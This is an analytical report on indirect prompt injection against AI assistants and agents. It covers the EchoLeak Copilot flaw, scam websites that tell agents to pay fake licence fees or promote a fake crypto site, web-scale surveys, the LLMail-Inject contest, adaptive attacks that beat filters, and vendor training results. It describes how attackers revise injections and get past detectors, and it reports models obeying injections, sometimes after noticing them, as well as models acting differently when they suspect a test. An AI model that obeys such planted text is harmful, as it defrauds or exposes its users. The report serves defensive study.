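Microsoft had given Copilot several protections against this kind of attack. A classifier checked for indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, and a browser rule allowed images to load only from approved addresses, much like the rule Microsoft had used to fix the Bing Chat flaw. Copilot also normally named its sources, which might have led a user to the strange email.

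Copilot had a filter for external content, but it did not stop the attack, whereas Bing Chat apparently did not check the open web page at all. In the earlier formula, Copilot's weakness was d, the detection rate, so applying the filter to more text would not have helped.

Ravia knew of no Copilot setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. On Bedrock and Foundry, by contrast, developers choose much of what the filters check.

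Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, recommend several further defences. Copilot could keep outside emails apart from internal documents and use them only when the user asks, or a person could approve any unusual outside request. Their table of which defences would stop which steps of the attack is theoretical, because they worked from public information and ran no experiments. They also mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations. This would restore a boundary between the company and outsiders but make Copilot less helpful to anyone whose work depends on email from clients.

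Ravia ends the post by recommending guardrails that Aim sells, so the claim that no existing public guardrail addresses the problem deserves some caution. The account of the attack itself is more reliable, since Microsoft accepted the report and changed its product.

### When Microsoft fixed it, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had begun partial repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May. Copilot thus stayed at least partly vulnerable for several months after the report. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711.

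INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government agency's database, classes the flaw's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 as critical. The score rates what an attacker could do, regardless of whether anyone has tried.

The copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page in a vulnerability database, has "No" beside "Exploited" and says that customers need to take no action. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and that Aim knew of none. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also relies on Microsoft's statement, so these accounts don't independently confirm one another.

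Microsoft is in the best position to know whether anyone attacked customers with EchoLeak, because it runs the service and can search its records. Silence from customers would be much weaker evidence because, as Reddy and Gujral note, a victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image. Their paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit and says prompt injection had been "weaponized", but these words describe a demonstration by researchers on a real product, and nobody has shown that a criminal used it.

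### Why an injected request can look ordinary

The third party behind an indirect injection often wants the model to do something it routinely does for its user, such as search a mailbox, recommend a shop or pay a bill. The action is harmful only because the user did not want it, so the request breaks no safety rule and needs no jailbreak phrasing.

In 2026 the security company Zscaler found a website that posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. It told visiting AI agents that they had to buy a three-dollar developer licence to get rid of an error. The software was fake and the money would have gone to a fraudster, but the request was not suspicious in itself. Many honest services charge for access, and a programmer might well want an agent to pay a small fee and carry on.

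There is a simple limit on what a filter can do with such a request. Suppose that the same passage appears on an honest site and on a fraudulent one, and that the filter reads only the passage. Since its input is identical, it must give both the same score, s. At any threshold t, it flags both passages if s ≥ t and neither if s < t. On pairs like this, therefore,

detection rate = false-alarm rate.

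A larger classifier or more training examples can't change this limit. The filter needs other information, such as who runs the site, what the user asked for and whether the user agreed to spend money. Most real scams differ from honest pages in some detail of their wording, so working filters can do better than the limit. But the more closely an attacker keeps to ordinary business language, the closer the filter's performance falls to the limit.

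Ravia proposes a test that depends less on wording. An email from outside a company should not be able to direct the model to the company's internal data, however the email is phrased. Ravia calls a breach of this principle an "LLM scope violation". The test depends on where a request came from and what it would affect. Designs that limit an agent's actions, such as CaMeL (covered later), use the same criteria.

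Some attackers still use the familiar phrases. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections in their survey openly tried to replace the model's task. We can't use that figure to estimate how common ordinary-looking requests are, because the survey's phrase search would have missed a page that only asked for a licence fee.

### Zscaler's two campaigns

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the licence scam and a second campaign. Both used search-engine tricks to attract visitors and included text that people would not see. The licence site also showed its payment options to human programmers, so its owner evidently did not rely on fooling machines. Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each of which led to a similar site.

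The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. Its hidden text contained a familiar override phrase, followed by instructions for the model to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. An assistant that obeyed could send its user to the fake site without taking any other action.

To test whether the licence scam would work on agents, Zscaler built one that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 language models. The test environment was closed, with no real money and no spending limit. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini paid, or 15% of the models tested. Zscaler doesn't report how often each one paid over repeated attempts. A spending limit might not have helped much. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to stay within agents' usual spending limits.

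To test the fake DeBank site, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the models which addresses they trusted. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when the material included the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. This fits the argument about ordinary requests, since the models did better when they had something to compare the page with. However, the test is too small to establish the effect firmly.

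Zscaler concluded that its tests showed "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report on the findings, makes clear that the payments took place only in the laboratory. The best evidence about real victims comes from the cryptocurrency wallet named on the licence site. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. The site also accepted cards, and card payments would not appear in the wallet, so an agent may have paid, although nobody has evidence of it.

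OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes the campaigns in Zscaler's report as "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler's report documents no such losses. An AI system generated the OECD summary, and the page carries a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. Even so, anyone who counts incidents from the database could record a theft that nobody has shown took place.

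### Google's search of the public web

Google published the results of a broader search in April 2026. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion web pages each month. They searched it for well-known injection phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and then checked the findings by hand.

The first step mostly turned up harmless material, such as research papers and security articles that quote attacks. Some security pages address AI agents directly. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on web injections by telling agents not to follow the commands it quotes. A simple search could count this warning as an attack.

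Among the genuine injections, Google found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests for a site's summary to include certain context, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. Google classed only attempts to steal or destroy data as malicious. The attempts to steal data were few and unsophisticated, and one of the examples was a website author's experiment. Some pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

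Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. It also reports no case of an agent following the instructions on one of these pages. The archive leaves out most social media, where attackers may behave differently.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported on Google's findings and similar work by the security company Forcepoint, and described the web as filling up with traps for agents. Google's own account is more restrained, describing mainly individual authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

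### Who plants the text, and how often models obey it

Khodayari and colleagues published their survey the same month, using pages Common Crawl had collected in October 2025 and examples from two other search services. It gives the absolute numbers that Google's report lacks. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to extract confidential information, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by demanding a positive review. More than half were meant to disrupt the model's work, often with instructions to produce random numbers or other nonsense.

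The researchers label these disruptive instructions "offensive", but many may be defensive. Site operators had put 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data on their own sites, and an operator who dislikes automated copying has an obvious reason to spoil the results. Greshake was right that an attacker can use a comment on somebody else's site, but visitors had left only 220 of the injections in this sample, in places such as comment sections.

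These texts also tend to stay in place. The researchers found year-old archived copies of some of the pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. A large count in one survey therefore doesn't mean that attacks have recently surged.

To test the injections, the researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when software had converted the page to plain text and 1.1% when the model received the page's HTML code, which gave clues that the text was hidden. Some of the low rates are misleading because some pages were too long for certain models, which returned errors instead of answers. In six runs, the model warned about the injection but still obeyed it.

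If a model summarises pages at random, the survey's rate of about eight affected pages per million and a 1.6% success rate imply roughly one successful injection per eight million pages. Most of these would spoil a summary rather than steal anything. The estimate doesn't apply to agents that shop or write software, because scammers use search results to bring such agents to their pages.

### Check Point's fivefold rise

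According to *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, from the security company Check Point, indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months. The figure is based on detections of longer malicious payloads between March and May 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* also presents the growth in these detections as evidence that indirect injection is increasing.

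Length doesn't reliably show where an attack came from, since users can paste long jailbreaks into a chat. Detections can increase because a company has gained customers, improved its filter or started checking more text. Even if attacks did increase fivefold, the number of detections doesn't show whether any model followed the attacker's instructions.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Evidence that a system obeyed |
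|---|---|---|---|
| Ravia | One attack on Copilot, built by researchers | Reported January 2025, fixed in May | In the researchers' demonstration |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns using 11 websites | Published July 2026 | 4 of 26 models paid in a test |
| Google | Change in malicious injections on archived pages | November 2025 to February 2026 | None reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections, from site owners as well as attackers | Mainly October 2025 | 81 of 5,200 test runs |
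| Check Point | Change in detections of longer malicious payloads | March to May 2026 | A detection can't show this |

Zscaler and Check Point sell protection against the attacks they report, which gives them a reason to choose alarming headlines. Their findings may still be accurate, and Zscaler published enough detail for others to check the websites. Google also sells security services, but it wants people to trust its AI products.

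Google expects these attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more that is worth exploiting and attackers can automate their work. Both reasons are sound, even though the injections of early 2026 were clumsy. The clumsiness suggests that many of the people planting text so far have had little to gain from it, so their attempts are a poor guide to what a patient thief would write.

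## LLMail-Inject: document filters tested against persistent attackers

In December 2024, Microsoft launched LLMail-Inject, a contest with prizes for getting a hostile email past the defences of a simulated assistant. The prizes gave participants a reason to keep revising their attacks, an incentive that many people who plant injections on public websites have lacked. The defences ran every time the model read an email, so the contest did not have the gap that Greshake and colleagues suspected in Bing Chat. Sahar Abdelnabi, who had worked on the Bing Chat study and was by then at Microsoft, helped organise the contest.

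### How the contest worked

Under Microsoft's published rules, each attempt was a single email to an imaginary user. The user's assistant could read the mailbox, answer questions about it and send emails. Participants had to make the assistant send an email that the user hadn't asked for.

To do this, the attacker's email had to pass three stages. The assistant had to load it into the context window, the defence had to miss it, and the model had to obey it by calling the tool that sends email. The chance of success was therefore

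r × (1 − d) × o,

where r is the chance that the assistant loads the email, d is the detection rate for emails it loads, and o is the chance that the model obeys an email the defence has missed.

The contest had four scenarios. In two of them, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, so the assistant always loaded the attacker's email and r was 1. In the third, the user asked about a topic, and the search had to retrieve the attacker's email, as in EchoLeak. The fourth worked the same way, but the attacker also had to steal sensitive data from the mailbox.

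Microsoft compared four defences and a combination of all of them. Prompt Shields checked the text with a classifier. TaskTracker applied a classifier to the model's internal activity to detect when it had drifted from its task. The third defence used a language model as a judge. The fourth, spotlighting, marks external content but doesn't block anything. Each defence was tested with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Four scenarios, five defence settings and two models made 40 levels.

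Participants knew which defence they faced. After each attempt, they learned whether the assistant had loaded the email, whether the defence had detected it and whether the model had called a tool, but they never saw what the model wrote.

Separate feedback on each stage can save an attacker a lot of work. For example, if a random rewording had a one in ten chance of passing each of three stages, an attacker who learned only whether the whole attack worked would need about 1,000 attempts on average. With feedback on each stage, the attacker could work on one stage at a time and would need about 30. The real saving would be smaller, because a change that makes the model more likely to comply may also trigger the filter.

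### What the participants achieved

Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 370,724 submissions from 621 registered participants in 224 teams. That averages about 600 per participant and more than 9,000 per level. The two best teams, one of which was a single person, each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two solved 35.

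The announcement doesn't give success rates for each defence or scenario, but the winner must have beaten every defence setting in at least four levels. Each setting appeared in eight levels, and the winner failed only four levels in total.

| Levels grouped by | Levels in each group | Fewest a team with 36 can have solved | Fewest a team with 35 can have solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence setting | 8 | 4 | 3 |
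| Scenario | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Model | 20 | 16 | 15 |

All four teams therefore beat every defence several times, including the combination, and solved at least half the levels that required stealing data. Two of the teams came from the security company Trend Micro, and one of these credited its early lead to its experience building injection detectors. Another of the top four, however, told Microsoft that the contest was beginner-friendly and didn't require extensive knowledge.

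The rules allowed Microsoft to extend the contest beyond 20 January 2025 if at least a tenth of the levels (four of the 40) had each been solved by three teams or fewer. It ran until February, which suggests that at least four levels were still difficult after six weeks. Participants had a good reason to work on these levels, because a level lost 15% of its value with each team that solved it.

A level counted as solved after one success, so these results don't show how often an attack would work on a live product. Both models were fairly weak for their time. The scoring covered only attacks, so we can't tell how many ordinary emails the defences would have blocked.

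In March 2025, Microsoft opened a second contest with two of the same scenarios and stronger defences. It updated Prompt Shields and the other detectors, and changed the system prompt to discourage the model from following instructions in emails. It also added a blocklist built from the first contest's successful submissions and designed to catch paraphrases of them.

The organisers later released a dataset of 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants. It has more participants than the first contest, presumably because it includes people who joined for the second. It has fewer unique submissions than the first contest received in total, probably because people tried the same email on several levels.

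### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Most of the detection rates earlier in this report came from fixed tests, in which the testers choose the attacks before they run the filter. For example, *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of injection detectors, simulates an attacker that draws texts from six types of injection. Unlike an adaptive attacker, it gets no feedback from the detector and doesn't revise its texts.

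A fixed test measures a filter's average performance. If the filter flags 990 of 1,000 test attacks, its detection rate is 99%. But an adaptive attacker needs only one text that the filter misses and the model obeys. If there are a million ways to word a request and the filter catches 99% of them, 10,000 still get past it. The detection rate doesn't show how long an attacker with feedback would take to find one of these.

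*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the search tends to succeed. Most defences check whether external content looks or behaves like a known injection. The attacker writes that content, so they can change whatever the defence examines while keeping the same goal. The user's request would be a steadier basis for the decision because the attacker can't alter it.

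He and colleagues tested seven defences, including spotlighting and Prompt Guard, on the agent benchmark AgentDojo. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that they describe as vulnerable.

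Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack more directly, using the same 1,024 tasks for both. They began with injections from real websites, which succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. Their software then revised each failed injection based on what the agent did, for up to 64 attempts in total. Success rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

This compares one attempt with up to 64, so some of the increase would have occurred without any feedback. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain most of it. The agent with the highest final rate, 95.4%, had followed the original injection on only 0.59% of tasks. If each of 64 independent attempts had the same 0.59% chance, the share of tasks on which at least one succeeded would be

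1 − 0.9941⁶⁴ ≈ 32%.

The revisions evidently made the attacks better. They also exposed weaknesses the agents shared, since attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of the tasks, even though the software had optimised its attacks for each agent separately.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although the original papers for the majority had reported rates near zero.

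A detector with a good score can still fail when the data comes from a new source, even if nobody is trying to get past it. Fomin treats this problem separately from adaptive attackers. A developer needs to test for both, because a filter that does well on emails from an unfamiliar company may still fail against someone who studies it.

### Detecting an injection and predicting obedience

Detecting an injected instruction doesn't show that the model would have followed it, and a filter that catches most injections may still miss the ones the model would follow.

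*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) examined this difference with five methods that read a model's internal activity. Two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each received 2,000 attacks. Every attack was in external content that came with a legitimate task, such as writing a summary. Another language model judged whether each answer had followed the injected instruction. Quoting the instruction, refusing it or warning about it didn't count as following it. Qwen followed the injected instruction in 800 attacks and Gemma in 569.

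The researchers compared the obeyed attacks and the resisted attacks separately with the same 1,000 harmless texts. The table gives the AUC for each comparison. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
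| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield is a classifier that learns to tell prompts with injections from clean ones. The J-lens, a tool from Anthropic, translates a model's internal activity into words, which the researchers searched for attack-related concepts. Both methods were better at detecting attacks that the models resisted than attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy to detect and easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one can go undetected and still influence the answer.

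Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has moved from the trusted instruction to the external content, was the best at detecting obeyed attacks on both models. This makes sense because a model can't carry out an injected instruction without using the text that contains it. The role-confusion method, which the researchers adapted from Ye and colleagues, measures whether the model treats external content as a system prompt. It also did better on obeyed attacks.

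The exposure probe fits this explanation less well. Its designers trained it to detect whether an agent had just read an injection, regardless of what the agent did next, yet it too did better on attacks the agent obeyed. The successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in length, wording or type. Gupta and Tembey used only two models and one prompt format, and adapted some of the methods to fit it. They also replaced some failed attacks with revised versions that worked, so the share of attacks that succeeded partly reflects those replacements. The attacker in their test never saw the detectors' scores, and we don't know how well Attention Tracker would do against an attacker who could see them.

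Even so, a filter with PIShield's pattern could look much more effective than it is. In a hypothetical example, a model would obey 10% of the attacks it reads, and a filter detects 90% of all attacks. If the filter detects the attacks the model would obey as often as it detects the others, 1% of attacks succeed. But if it detects only half of the attacks the model would obey and about 94% of the others, its overall detection rate is still 90%, and 5% of attacks succeed. NIST warned that filters and models can share weaknesses in this way when they rely on similar abilities.

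*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that base models already register injections internally before any training to behave as assistants, but later training doesn't reliably turn this into safe behaviour. Gupta and Tembey describe 634 cases in which the paper's exposure probe detected an injection that a small Qwen model had read. In 47% of them, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 31%, its reasoning didn't mention the risk.

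Chen and colleagues found something similar when they tested 15 models as both detectors and agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in a separate test. This figure overstates how often models recognised an attack but followed it anyway, because some of them flagged almost anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 also flagged 69% of harmless pages in the same format.

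### Blocking only the attacks that would work

Refusing to answer is usually the right response when a user types a jailbreak. With an indirect injection, however, the user has done nothing wrong and still needs the task done, such as a summary or a booking. If an assistant stops whenever a filter detects an injection, anyone who can add text to a document can prevent the assistant from using that document, even if the model would have ignored the injected instruction.

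Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, try to avoid this with two small classifiers that read the model's attention before it begins to answer. One estimates whether the text contains an injection, and the other whether the model will obey it. The system blocks the text only if both answers are yes. To measure unnecessary blocking, the researchers calculate

blocked attacks that the model would have resisted ÷ all attacks that the model would have resisted.

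This measure differs from the false-alarm rate, which covers only texts without an injection. A filter with no false alarms could still score 100% on this measure if it blocked every document with an injection that the model would have ignored.

The results confirm that detecting an injection is different from predicting whether it will succeed. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, the first classifier separated injected from clean texts perfectly (AUC 1.000), but its score was much worse at predicting which attacks would succeed (AUC 0.707). The second classifier, which Qin and colleagues trained to predict success, averaged 0.953 across six models and four tasks.

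The approach is appealing but riskier than ordinary blocking, because if the second classifier wrongly predicts that the model will resist, the system lets through an attack it has already detected. The approach also requires access to the model's internals and a clear record of which text is external, so a business that rents its model usually couldn't use it. For an agent that can transfer money, blocking a few documents unnecessarily may be better.

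### The case for keeping filters

Filters are still useful because they stop many common attacks, make attackers work harder and can reveal repeated attempts. The evidence is strongest for stopping common attacks. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on their collection of web pages, most of which contained injections from real websites. When it read the pages' HTML, it caught about 98% of the attacks and falsely flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, less than a hundredth of the cost of using a frontier model.

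The test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, so the detector would probably do worse on pages from other sources. The benefit is also smaller than a reader might expect from the 98% figure, because the agents in the adaptive tests followed at most 4% of the unrevised injections. But a service that reads millions of pages would still have many successful attacks to prevent, and the filter takes little compute.

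How much a filter raises an attacker's costs is less certain. He et al. considered it too expensive to run every adaptive attack on all 420 of their cases, which shows that adapting an attack costs something. But LLMail-Inject's prizes totaled $10,000, with $4,000 going to the winner, and a thief after a company's confidential email may expect to gain far more.

Some defences barely slow a persistent attacker. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its attempts to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds. Across nine configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With a separate output filter in the application's code, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This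 is good evidence for output filters where the developer can specify exactly what must not leave the system, but little evidence that they would stop false summaries, which have no fixed content to look for.

Repeated attempts can also help a defender who keeps records, which is how Microsoft was able to build its blocklist for the second contest. If a filter detects each attempt with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all go unnoticed is

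(1 − d)ⁿ.

Even a filter that detects only half of attempts would miss all ten of an attacker's attempts only about once in a thousand times. Somebody still has to notice the alarms, which is hard if there are also thousands of false ones. Grouping alarms by sender or website helps, because ten from one address in an afternoon are more suspicious than ten from unrelated sources.

The attacker may also practise elsewhere. The winner of LLMail-Inject pointed out that a real attacker would first test on their own account, where they could read the model's answers. If the filter is public, as Prompt Guard is, the attacker can run it privately. The target company might then receive only the final email, with no earlier failed attempts to alert it.

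## OpenAI and Anthropic: training models to ignore instructions in external content

Participants in LLMail-Inject got emails past every defence, but their attacks still worked only if the model obeyed them. In the contest's formula, o is the chance that the model obeys an attack the defence has missed. OpenAI and Anthropic lower o by training their models to ignore instructions in external content. Both companies now report very low values of o on many tests, but the values vary a lot with the setting and the number of attempts.

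### OpenAI's ranking of sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models were easy to hijack because they often gave text from strangers the same priority as the developer's system prompt. They proposed training models to give the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and finally tool results, which include web pages.

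A model can still follow a low-ranked instruction if it fits the developer's purpose. For example, a user can ask a car sales assistant to answer in Spanish. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. A demand to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned, and so is an unrelated question about physics. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can, and refuse only if it has no other way to proceed.

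The researchers therefore trained the model to refuse when a user types a DAN prompt, but to continue the user's task when a web page contains an injection.

The training examples for aligned instructions start from a complete request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. A language model splits the request into parts, and the researchers place the parts at different ranks. The model being trained learns to respond as it would have to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, it learns to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

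To train against hostile web pages, the researchers took existing examples of a model browsing the web and had a second model insert instructions into the search results. They rewarded the second model when it misled the browsing model, so it learned to write more effective injections. They then trained the browsing model to give its original answer despite the injections.

In these examples, every instruction in a web page or tool result counted as misaligned. This rule is crude, because the paper's examples of aligned instructions include a link inviting readers to click for a basketball score, and an agent that ignored all such text couldn't use many websites. Wallace and colleagues listed the rule among the things to refine.

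OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the examples and compared it with a version trained the same way but without them. Robustness improved on every main test, by up to 63%. The researchers had deliberately left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Robustness to these improved too, by up to 34%, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of attacks.

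The trained model also refused more harmless requests in two tests, one with questions about the system prompt and one with requests worded like jailbreaks. OpenAI designed both tests to provoke these refusals, so ordinary users would probably have noticed little difference. A simpler method, writing the ranking into the system prompt, was much less effective than training.

### A learned ranking and an enforced boundary

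Wallace and colleagues compare their ranking to the privileges in an operating system, but the comparison fits their aim better than their result. An operating system won't open a protected file for a program that lacks permission, however the program words its request. Training doesn't give a model this kind of check. It only changes how likely the model is to follow each part of what it reads.

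The ranking also depends on where the developer's software puts the text. If the software pastes a web page into the user's message, the page gets the same rank as the user's own instructions. Ye and colleagues found that even when the software labels the page correctly, the model may respond more to the page's wording than to its label.

A model trained to rank instructions by source can still fail often under repeated attack. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B on the instruction hierarchy, and *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using two automated attackers that revised each injection up to about 250 times. One attacker hijacked the model on 50% of the tasks and the other on 92.5%. The tasks were difficult to defend because the researchers had picked ones where simple attacks had already worked on another unprotected model (Zorz, 2026,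 *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). Even so, a fixed permission would not have weakened as the attackers kept trying.

### Training against automated attackers

OpenAI has since made its attacking models much stronger. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals did. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

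In 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, a model that sends an attack, observes how the target responds and tries again. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train it as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits this training with a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest test of direct injection.

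Researchers elsewhere have extended the ranking to five levels in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which penalises some violations more than others during training. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules counts as worse than a conflict between two low levels. Five levels give ten pairs that can conflict, while three levels give only three, so the model has many more cases to learn.

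### What OpenAI's scores measure

Companies publish their safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's recent cards give separate scores for direct and indirect injection.

The direct test puts attacks in the user's messages, and the indirect test puts them in content that an agent reads. Each score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, averaged over single queries.

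| Model | Direct injection resisted | Indirect injection resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% |

The Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the direct score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The other two models are GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to paying ChatGPT users, and GPT-6 Luna, which it offers to free users. Their system card is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, and the scores shown for them come from a Chinese news report on that card, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. OpenAI has since issued its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so these are no longer its newest models.

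GPT-6 Sol failed on about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks and 287 in 10,000 indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, treats the 2.86-point gap between the two scores as the weakness that matters most for agents. Indirect attacks are probably the greater danger for an agent, but the gap doesn't show this, because the two tests use different attacks and tasks, and some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. As with Bing Chat, only a test that uses the same attacks on both channels could isolate the effect of the channel.

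The direct score is also a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI tests separately. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 91.5% of a fixed set of jailbreaks about hacking. The jailbreak test left out the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the model, so the real product would have been harder to jailbreak.

Small differences between system cards are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Luna failed on 4.20% of indirect attacks, while TechRepublic reported 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The newer model appears to have done worse, but in its September card OpenAI described an earlier release of GPT-6 Luna as substantially better than its predecessor. The model or the test may have changed between the cards.

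### OpenAI's own attacker and Gray Swan's attacks

OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so a model could do very well on the test partly because it has learned how GPT-Red attacks. OpenAI also reports results on attacks from Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one such contest, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models while trying to keep the user from noticing. At least some attacks succeeded against every model.

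On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a reduction by a factor of about three. On OpenAI's own indirect test, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Counting 15 attempts instead of one explains little of the difference, because converting Gray Swan's figures to single attempts, assuming independence, raises the factor only to about 3.5. The training evidently helped against other people's attacks too, but much less than it did on OpenAI's own test.

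Another of OpenAI's tests shows that a good score can mislead. An agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resisted 96% of indirect injections in the ordinary test, followed the board's instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use, though an attacker would also revise a hostile page to provoke it.

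Models can also recognise that they are being tested. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its newer models do this more often, and sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. If a model is more suspicious during tests than in real use, its score will overstate its resistance to prompt injection.

OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be useful. Retiring them is reasonable, but it makes progress harder to follow over several years, and OpenAI still chooses the replacements.

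### Anthropic's results by setting

Anthropic has published figures that separate the model's own resistance from the effect of added safeguards. It tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The percentages are shares of all the attacks each model encountered.

| Model in the browser | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
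|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

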